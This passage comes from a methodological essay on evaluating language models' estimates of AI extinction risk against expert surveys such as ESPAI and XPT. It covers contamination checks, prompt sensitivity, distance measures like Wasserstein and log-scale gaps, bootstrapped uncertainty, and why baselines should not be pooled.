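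An evaluator can't test every combination of these choices. A sensible minimum is to choose one main prompt before seeing any answers, run it several times, and then change one feature at a time. If the estimate stays between 8% and 12%, the choice of prompt matters little for most comparisons. If it ranges from 2% to 30%, the evaluator should report that range, because no single figure represents the model's answers.

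### How a model may have learned the answer

Contamination is hard to avoid with ESPAI. AI Impacts describes the 2023 survey on an open wiki page, the paper is freely available, and many news articles repeat the main results. Any training set that covers a large share of the public web probably includes some of this material.

In Kauk's study, the explanations in almost 600 of the models' 3,210 answers (18%) contained a word such as "survey", "poll", "researcher" or "expert". This is good evidence that human opinion influences what many models write about the subject, but a poor measure of how many estimates come from that opinion.

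The count could be too low because it would miss an explanation that mentioned only AI Impacts or a well-known author, and it didn't cover the reasoning that many models write before they answer. It could also be too high, since a model might write that experts disagree without having used any expert's number. The required format also put the explanation after the probability, so unless a model had reasoned beforehand, it wrote the number first and then justified it.

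Kauk has published the raw replies, so others could check whether answers that mention experts are closer to 5% or 10% than the rest, or how many of them cite a specific result correctly.

### Asking a model what it remembers

One check is to ask a model for the survey result, naming the survey, the wave and the question. This request should be in a separate conversation from the one asking for the model's own estimate, since a model that has just given the survey figure may repeat it as its own.

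A correct reply of "5%" is weak evidence of memory, because 5% is an easy guess. More specific details are a better test, because few models would guess that 1,321 people answered the general question or that their mean was 16.2%. It also helps to ask a trick question, such as what the median answer to the general question was in 2016. AI Impacts didn't ask that question in 2016, so a model that confidently gives a median is making it up, and its correct answers for other years deserve less trust.

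A model that can't recall the result may still have been trained on it. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four well-known psychological questionnaires. When asked to write out an item from its number, the models on average came no closer to the original than a general description of the trait it measures would have. But they filled in a missing keyword correctly 39% of the time (79% for GPT-5), and when shown an item, they almost always identified the trait correctly.

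*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models on a questionnaire in Lithuanian. When trying to recall items, 22 of them never came close to the published wording, and models that remembered more of the questionnaire were no better at imitating human respondents. The paper concludes that word-for-word memory doesn't explain how well the models did. That seems right, but for ESPAI it matters more whether a model has absorbed the results. A model can learn that AI researchers give figures of about 5% or 10% without memorizing the exact wording of the question. Similarly, Doudkin's models declined to recite the published tables, but he accepts that they may still have drawn on what they had learned from those tables.

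Successful recall is also limited evidence, because it shows that the model has seen the result but not that its own estimate comes from it. Kauk's models, for example, gave a median of 10% on a question where the survey median was 5%, so they did not simply copy the survey's answer.

### Changing the wording

Researchers also check for memorization by rewording test questions. A model that has memorized the answer to a particular wording should do worse when the wording changes but the correct answer doesn't. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models this way on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and most of the models became less accurate as the wording moved away from the original. DeepSeek-R1 lost very little accuracy, yet it did best of the six at partly reconstructing hidden parts of the test. So rewording can miss memorization that doesn't depend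 on exact phrases.

Rewording a question to test for memorisation works less well for opinions than for exams. A reworded exam question still has the same correct answer, but rewording the extinction question may change its meaning. People's answers also change with the wording, so a change in a model's answer doesn't by itself show that the model had memorised the survey.

ESPAI helps with part of this problem because it shows how researchers answered different versions of the question. They gave higher probabilities when the question named human inability to control AI, although that covers fewer disasters than the general question. An evaluator could put both versions to a model in separate conversations. A model that reasons carefully about what the questions cover should give the narrower one an equal or lower probability. If it repeats the researchers' mistake and gives 5% for the general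 version and 10% for the narrower one, it is probably reproducing something it learned from people. But we still couldn't tell whether that was the survey's results or a habit of thought found throughout human writing.

### Results published after training

The best protection against contamination is to use results the model can't have seen, such as data that were never public. *Beyond Averages* used an unpublished experiment from 2010, and the models reproduced the general pattern of the shoppers' choices but not their variety. For the number of packets bought, no model did better than assuming that every condition had the same spread of answers as all the shoppers together.

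Another approach is to use results published after the model's training text ended. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) used a version of GPT-4o whose training text ended in October 2023. The model predicted the findings of papers from 2024 more accurately than those from any other year, so the paper argues that memory was unlikely to explain its success. But research often circulates as drafts before publication, so some of the 2024 findings may have been online by October 2023.

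Results from ESPAI's 2024 wave could also have leaked in the 21 months before AI Impacts published them, but the public record suggests that few did. In July 2025, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum asked for newer surveys like the one from 2023 (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon, and the AI Impacts FAQ also describes them as "coming soon". A talk or a draft could still have mentioned a figure or two, but a single early mention would be far less likely to affect a model than the many articles about the 2023 results.

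Most of Kauk's models probably qualify for the test, since they came out before September 2026 and had no web access. For newer models, evaluators need to know the date when the training text ended. Developers don't always disclose that date, and they may add later text when they update a model.

An evaluator could then ask a model to predict the December 2024 results. The natural benchmark is a prediction that nothing had changed since 2023. That benchmark is fairly hard to beat, because copying the 2023 share of researchers who answered 10% or more would give an error of only about four percentage points.

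Doudkin had the same difficulty with American survey data. He calculated unpublished results for three narrow groups and asked models to predict them. The models' best predictions were off by about 7.5 points on average, while repeating the published national figures for every group gave an error of 7.0 points. The models' success on the national figures had hidden how poorly they predicted other results.

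Models may also be poor at following changes in opinion over time. Giarimpampa and colleagues asked models to reproduce yearly surveys of security professionals from 2017 to 2025. The professionals' answers changed over those years, but the models' answers changed little. The models' answers matched the professionals' weakly throughout, and no better for years before a model's training ended than for years after. If models treat expert opinion on AI risk in the same way, they will give much the same distribution whichever ESPAI wave the prompt names.

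A single survey result is a small test, since a model could have correctly predicted the 2024 rise in concern by guessing. A survey with many results would be better. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Delphi study, collected ratings of 24 risks from 272 experts in late 2025. A model is much less likely to get the order of 24 risks roughly right by luck than to get one number right. This test would suit models whose training text ended before the results appeared.

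### Why a match at 10% proves little

Kauk's models and the researchers in the December 2024 survey both gave a median answer of 10%. Most of the models can't have copied the survey's result, but they may not have reached the figure independently.

The figure of 10% was already common in public discussion, partly through ESPAI's question about loss of control and the estimates of Hinton and Amodei. In January 2024 AI Impacts also announced on social media that about a third to a half of researchers gave more than 10%, and news sites including DailyAI reproduced the post. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate for this century included about 10 percentage points from AI. A model trained on these numbers, along with some much lower ones and a few near certainty, could easily answer 10%, as could a researcher who had seen them before filling in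 a questionnaire.

Ten per cent is also a natural answer for anyone who thinks a risk is serious but unlikely. People who answer in round numbers have few to choose from between 1% and 20%, so two groups can give the same answer without having much in common. The agreement among many models adds less than it seems to, because models trained on much the same text don't give independent answers. Kauk suspects that developers' choices in training also bring the answers closer together.

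He sees two patterns that go beyond an average of human writing: more expensive models give higher risk estimates, and longer reasoning raises the upper end of their ranges. The first pattern may still come from memory. Han and colleagues found that larger models tended to have learned more about the questionnaires than smaller ones from the same developer. If expensive models have also learned more from writing on AI safety, where estimates are high, they would give higher numbers even if they were no better at assessing the risk. I don't think we can tell from the price pattern which explanation is right.

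As a stronger test, Kauk suggests training a model without any published estimates and seeing what it answers. That would be expensive, and removing every trace of such a widely discussed subject would be difficult. A cheaper test is to ask an existing model for many related estimates that nobody has published, such as the risk if governments halted the largest training runs for five years, or if AI progress took twice as long as expected. The answers should change in sensible directions and be consistent with each other. Good results wouldn't prove independent judgment, since a model can learn how such arguments usually go. But a model that gave 10% in every case would very likely be repeating a familiar number.

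Kauk's paper has 10% in its title, so models trained on text from November 2026 onwards may learn that 10% is what AI systems answer, which would contaminate future tests. Evaluators who want to study how models answered before then will need access to older versions, which developers often withdraw.

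## Computing the score

The last step is to express the gap between the model's answers and the experts' as a number. The choice of measure can change which model scores better. On ESPAI's general extinction question in 2023, a model that answers 5% is slightly closer to the researchers than one that answers 10% if we average the gaps, but further away if we square the gaps before averaging them.

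Ten invented expert answers, in per cent, are enough to show how this happens:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 70

Their median is 5% and their mean is 15.3%, so they are lopsided in much the same way as the real ones.

### Percentile

Because many experts give the same round numbers, the usual formula for a percentile counts ties as half:

percentile = 100 × (number of experts below + ½ × number equal) / number of experts

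If a model answers 10%, six of the ten experts gave lower answers and one gave the same answer, so the model's percentile is 100 × 6.5 / 10, or 65. An answer of 5% gets a percentile of 50.

A percentile near 50 means that the answer is near the middle of the experts' answers, as it must be to be called typical. But the percentile doesn't measure how far apart answers are. Answers of 11% and 19% both get a percentile of 70, because no expert gave an answer between them, and answers of 71% and 100% both get 100.

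### Difference from the median

The simplest score is how far the model's answer is from the experts' median. We can subtract the median or divide by it, and as with the XPT groups, the choice can change which answer counts as closer. If the median is 5%, an answer of 10% is 5 points above it and an answer of 0.5% is 4.5 points below it, so 0.5% is closer by subtraction. By division, 10% is closer, because it is twice the median while 0.5% is a tenth of it.

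Both versions discard everything about the experts except their median, including how much they disagree.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance uses all the answers. It is the average distance answers must be moved to turn one distribution into another. For two sets of *n* answers, we sort each set from lowest to highest, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on, and average the gaps:

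*W* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|

Here *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th lowest expert answer and *y*ᵢ is the *i*-th lowest model answer. If the sets differ in size, we can repeat answers until the sets are the same size. For example, with ten expert answers and five model answers, we would count each model answer twice.

If a model gives the same number all ten times, its distance is the average gap between that number and the experts' answers. For an answer of 10%, the gaps are 10, 10, 9, 8, 5, 5, 0, 10, 30 and 60 points, which average 14.7. The table compares this with other answers and also gives the average squared gap, another common measure.

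| Model always answers | Average gap (points) | Excess over the best answer | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.3 | 1.6 | 705.5 |
| 5% | 13.7 | 0 | 577.5 |
| 10% | 14.7 | 1.0 | 499.5 |
| 15.3% | 16.8 | 3.1 | 471.4 |

The average gap is smallest at the median. Suppose the model raises its answer from 5% to 6%. It moves one point away from the six experts who answered 5% or less and one point closer to the other four, so the average gap grows by 0.2. Any move away from the median likewise takes the model further from most of the experts. By this measure, a model that answers 0% does better than one that gives these experts' exact mean.

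Squaring the gaps reverses the order because it gives large gaps far more weight. For a model that answers 5%, the expert who answered 70% contributes 4,225 of the total 5,775. The average squared gap equals the variance of the experts' answers (471.4 here) plus the square of the model's distance from their mean, so it is smallest when the model answers the mean. An evaluator who picks one of these measures is therefore choosing either the median or the mean as the ideal answer, and should report that choice.

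### How much of the score is the experts' disagreement

The model that answers 10% has a distance of 14.7 points, and no single number could have scored below 13.7. That minimum is the average gap between the experts' answers and their median, so it measures how much the experts disagree with each other. It makes up 93% of the model's score, and the remaining point comes from the model's choice of number.

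It is therefore better to report how much the model's distance exceeds that of the best single answer, either instead of the raw distance or alongside it. This excess also makes comparisons between questions fairer. A model's raw distance can be higher on one question than on another just because experts disagree more about the first.

In the real 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 53% of researchers answered the general question with less than 10%, and 47% answered 10% or more. A model that answers 10% instead of the median of 5% is at most five points further from each answer in the first group and five points closer to each answer in the second. Its excess is therefore at most 5 × (0.53 − 0.47), or about 0.3 points.

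The published results also put limits on the floor. The researchers' mean is 11.2 points above 5%, so their average gap to 5% must be at least 11.2 points. It can't be more than 16.2, since fewer than half of the researchers answered below 5% and none of those was more than five points below. A model that answers 10% gives double the experts' median, but it scores only 0.3 points worse than the best possible answer. Even at the lower limit, disagreement among researchers would make up about 97% of that model's distance.

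An answer of 10% scores better than one of 5% on the squared measure. With a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points, the average squared gap is about 567 for 10% and 654 for 5%.

### When the model gives a spread of answers

The Wasserstein distance can reach zero only if the model gives a spread of answers, so it is a good measure of how well a model predicts the way the experts answered. Suppose a model predicts that the ten answers will be 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 20 and 50. When both sets of answers are sorted, the gaps between them are 1, 1, 4, 3, 0, 5, 0, 10, 20 and 20. They average 6.4, less than half the distance of the best single answer, so the model has captured a good part of the disagreement.

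The same property makes the measure misleading for a model's own estimate. Suppose a model answers 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14% on five runs. If we average the runs first, its answer is 10% and the distance is 14.7. If we compare the five answers with the experts directly, the distance falls to 12.7. This is a better score than a model would get by giving the experts' exact median every time, only because the first model is less consistent. An evaluator could improve a model's score just by raising the temperature setting. For a model's own estimate, it is safer to average the runs and report the excess.

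Even a perfect guess would rarely score zero, because the experts who answered are only a sample. If we split the ten experts into one half that answered 0, 1, 5, 10 and 40 and another that answered 0, 2, 5, 20 and 70, the halves are 8.2 points apart. The model's guess was closer than that to the full set, at 6.4 points. With only ten experts, then, a distance of 6.4 can't show that the guess was wrong. Halves of a sample of 1,321 would be much closer together.

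A third use is to compare many models with many experts, taking one answer from each. Kauk compared the spread of his 241 models' answers with that of the researchers' answers using a Brown–Forsythe test, which is based on how far answers lie from the median of their own group. The test would give the same result if every model had answered 40 points higher, so it is evidence about how much the members of each group agree with each other, not about how close the models' answers are to the researchers'. The Wasserstein distance would reflect differences in both spread and level. It must be at least 6 points here, because it can't be smaller than the difference between the two means, 10.2% and 16.2%. Anyone could calculate the exact figure from the published data.

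### Ordered categories

Some survey questions offer ordered options, and for these we can count steps in place of percentage points. At each boundary between neighbouring options, we take the share of experts below the boundary, *F*ₖ, and the share of the model's answers below it, *G*ₖ, and add up the differences:

*D* = Σ |*F*ₖ − *G*ₖ|

The score, *D*, is the average number of steps that a model's answers would have to move to match the researchers' answers. The 2023 question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research had five options, from "much less" to "much more", and the shares of researchers below the four boundaries were 2%, 8%, 30% and 66%. A model that always answers "much more" has no answers below any boundary, so *D* = 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.30 + 0.66 = 1.06 steps. *D* is 0.74 for a model that always answers "more" and 1.14 for one that always answers "about the same".

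A measure that ignores the order of the options would score "more" and "much more" almost the same. It would count only the share of researchers who chose a different option from the model's, which is 64% if the model answers "more" and 66% if it answers "much more".

The step count also assumes that all steps are equal. If the step from "more" to "much more" were over 1.25 times as large as the others, "about the same" would be closer to the researchers' answers than "much more". When the ranking of two models depends on this assumption, it is better to publish the differences at each boundary and leave out the total.

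Converting bands of percentages to their midpoints can also mislead, because people favour round numbers, which tend to be at the edges of bands. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had its Harvard audience tick bands, and it gives 50%, the midpoint of the 40% to 60% band that held the median. Suppose the ten invented experts had ticked bands with edges at 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. The two who wanted to say 5% would tick the band from 5% to 10%, and its midpoint would put the median at 7.5%. The mean would rise from 15.3% to about 17%. When comparing bands with exact numbers, the safest method is to sort the exact numbers into the same bands and count the steps between bands.

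### Logarithmic scales and zeros

Someone who cares about ratios can measure the gaps on a logarithmic scale instead. The distance is then the average gap in tenfold steps:

*L* = (1/*n*) × Σ |log₁₀ *x*ᵢ − log₁₀ *m*|

Here *m* is the model's single answer. The two experts who answered 0% again need a replacement value, and the table tries two.

| Model always answers | Average gap in points | In tenfold steps, with zeros as 0.1% | In tenfold steps, with zeros as 0.0001% |
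|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15.2 | 1.54 | 2.14 |
| 5% | 13.7 | 0.74 | 1.34 |
| 20% | 18.7 | 0.93 | 1.53 |

The model that answers 0.1% is closer to the experts than the one that answers 20% when distance is measured in percentage points, but much further away on a logarithmic scale. This is because eight of the ten experts gave answers at least ten times as high as 0.1%. Each model's percentile is the same on both scales, since taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the answers.

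Replacing the zeros with a smaller number raises all three logarithmic distances by 0.6 steps, because it moves the zeros equally far from every model's answer that is above them. The excess over the best single answer therefore stays at about 0.2 steps for 20% and 0.8 for 0.1%, whichever replacement the evaluator uses, which is another reason to report the excess.

The value that replaces the experts' zeros can change a model's score when the model's answer is below that value. A model that answers 0.0001% has an excess of 3.8 steps if the zeros count as 0.1%, but 2.6 if they count as 0.0001%. Such an answer is realistic, since the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was that low. In these cases, the evaluator should try several replacement values and publish the range of scores. If a model answers 0%, its answer must be replaced with the same value as the experts' zeros.

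Whether a replacement is harmless also depends on how the answers are then summarized. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level ability their area had come since they started working in it. Three answered 0, and projecting the remaining time would have meant dividing by that zero, so the team changed these answers to about a billionth. This did no damage because the published result, 19 years, is a median. If the team had taken a mean, the three projections, each billions of years long, would have outweighed all the others.

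### One answer, several baselines

Here is how a model's answer of 10% compares with some of the figures evaluators might choose. The December 2024 figures come from Portfolio, and the XPT medians are the ones Grace and colleagues quote.

| Baseline | Value | 10% is | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI median, October 2023 | 5% | 2 times as high | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None |
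| ESPAI mean, October 2023 | 16.2% | 0.6 times | Same | None |
| ESPAI median, December 2024 | 10% | equal | Same | None |
| ESPAI mean, December 2024 | 18.3% | 0.5 times | Same | None |
| XPT existential-risk generalists, median, 2022 | 4.75% | 2.1 times | Extinction only | 2100 |
| XPT AI experts, median, 2022 | 3% | 3.3 times | Extinction only | 2100 |
| XPT nuclear and biological risk experts, median, 2022 | 2% | 5 times | Extinction only | 2100 |
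| XPT superforecasters, median, 2022 | 0.38% | 26 times | Extinction only | 2100 |

The model's answer is 26 times the superforecasters' median and about half the researchers' latest mean, so a writer could make the model seem alarmist or complacent by reporting only one of these comparisons.

If the model answered ESPAI's general question, only the four ESPAI rows compare answers to the same question. Those rows differ in survey date and kind of average. The XPT rows compare answers about different events and deadlines, and the XPT forecasts are older. Extinction by 2100 is one way the event in the general question could happen, so a consistent model that answers 10% to the general question must answer 10% or less to the XPT's. The multiples of 3.3 and 26 are therefore upper limits.

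The excess changes much less than the ratio does from one ESPAI wave to the other. An answer of 10% has an excess of at most 0.3 points against the 2023 answers, and none against the December 2024 answers, for which it is the best single answer.

### How uncertain the score is

A score is uncertain partly because it depends on which experts happened to answer. Bootstrapping estimates this part of the uncertainty by drawing ten answers at random from the original ten, putting each one back before drawing the next, and calculating the score from the answers drawn. Some experts can appear more than once and others not at all. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting scores is an approximate 95% interval.

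For the ten invented experts, about 96% of the resampled medians are between 1% and 25%. The model's 10% could therefore be anywhere from ten times the median of the wider group to less than half of it. Grace and colleagues quote similarly wide intervals for the XPT, also from resampling, of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. The model's ratio to the AI experts' median, 3.3, could therefore be anywhere from 1 to about 20, and its ratio to the superforecasters' median, 26, could be anywhere from 13 to 100. An evaluator can be confident that 10% is well above the median for superforecasters, but not that it is above the median for AI experts like those in the XPT.

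To compare two models, the evaluator should score both on each resample and take the difference between the scores. With ten experts, the distance of 14.7 for an answer of 10% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The difference of 1.0 between the answers of 10% and 5% has a margin of only about 3, because an unusually worried sample of experts raises both scores, but that is still too wide to say which model is closer. With the 1,321 researchers surveyed in 2023, the difference is 0.3, with an interval from roughly 0 to 0.6.

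Resampling should draw units that are independent of each other. In the XPT, teammates influenced each other, so it would be better to resample whole teams than individuals. Kauk resampled whole models 4,000 times to estimate how reliable their answers were, keeping all of a model's reasoning settings together. His 241 models come from only 33 developers, so for claims about AI systems in general, one could resample developers instead.

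The model's own answers vary too. If single runs typically differ by about 4 percentage points, as Kauk's figures imply, an average of five runs has a typical error of 4/√5, or 1.8 points. A model whose five runs average 10% might average between about 6.5% and 13.5% over many more runs. Against the ten experts, its excess would be 0.3 points at 6.5% and 2.4 points at 13.5%.

Neither kind of resampling accounts for experts who declined to answer because of their views. The evaluator can account for them by varying the assumed bias in the selection calculation from the discussion of non-response. Four of the ten experts answered 10% or more. If experts with estimates that high were twice as likely as others to reply, the share of experts below the model's 10% rises from 60% to 75%, and the excess rises from 1.0 to 2.5 points. If they were half as likely, the share falls to 43% and the excess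 falls to zero.

Resampling the experts and the model's runs together gives one interval for each assumed bias, and the evaluator can publish the intervals side by side. Merging them into one would require knowing how probable each assumed bias is, which nobody does. A full report on the invented example might read: "The model's average over five runs was 10%, with a likely range of 6.5% to 13.5%. An answer of 10% is higher than 60% of the experts' answers (95% interval 26% to 88%). That share would be 43% if experts who answered 10% or more had been half as likely as others to reply, and 75% if they had been twice as likely."

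### Why sources should stay separate

An evaluator who combines these baselines into one "expert view" has to choose weights that the sources can't supply, and the result depends on that choice. For example, the median was 5% in the 2023 ESPAI, 3% among the XPT's AI experts and 0.38% among its superforecasters. The plain average of these medians is 2.8%. Weighting them by number of respondents gives 4.7%, because more than nine in ten respondents come from ESPAI. Averaging on a logarithmic scale gives 1.8%. The model's 10% is then 3.6, 2.1 or 5.6 times the expert view, respectively.

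Weighting by the number of answers gives more influence to groups that are cheaper to recruit. Equal weights for each group aren't neutral either, since splitting the XPT's experts into three groups would give that tournament more influence. With any weights, an average of these medians combines estimates for two different events.

Pooling is defensible when every source used the same question and the evaluator sets the weights in advance and justifies them, for example by arguing that each group should count in proportion to its share of the field. The evaluator should still publish the result for each source so that readers who prefer other weights can calculate their own score.

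### Checking a published comparison

Readers can test most published comparisons with a few questions, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answers many of them. It quotes the question researchers were asked, gives the median and mean of their answers, and lists the differences that could explain the gap.

- Which group answered, how many of them, when, and what share of those invited?
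- Did the model get the experts' exact question, with the same event, deadline and answer format?
- Is the baseline a median or a mean, and would the conclusion survive a switch to the other?
- Is the model's answer an average of several runs, its guess about the experts, or a single reply?
- If there is a distance, what would the best single answer have scored?
- On a logarithmic scale, what happened to the zeros?
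- Does the stated range cover the choice of experts, the model's variation between runs and a plausible response bias?
- If the comparison pools several sources, what are the weights, and what does each source show alone?
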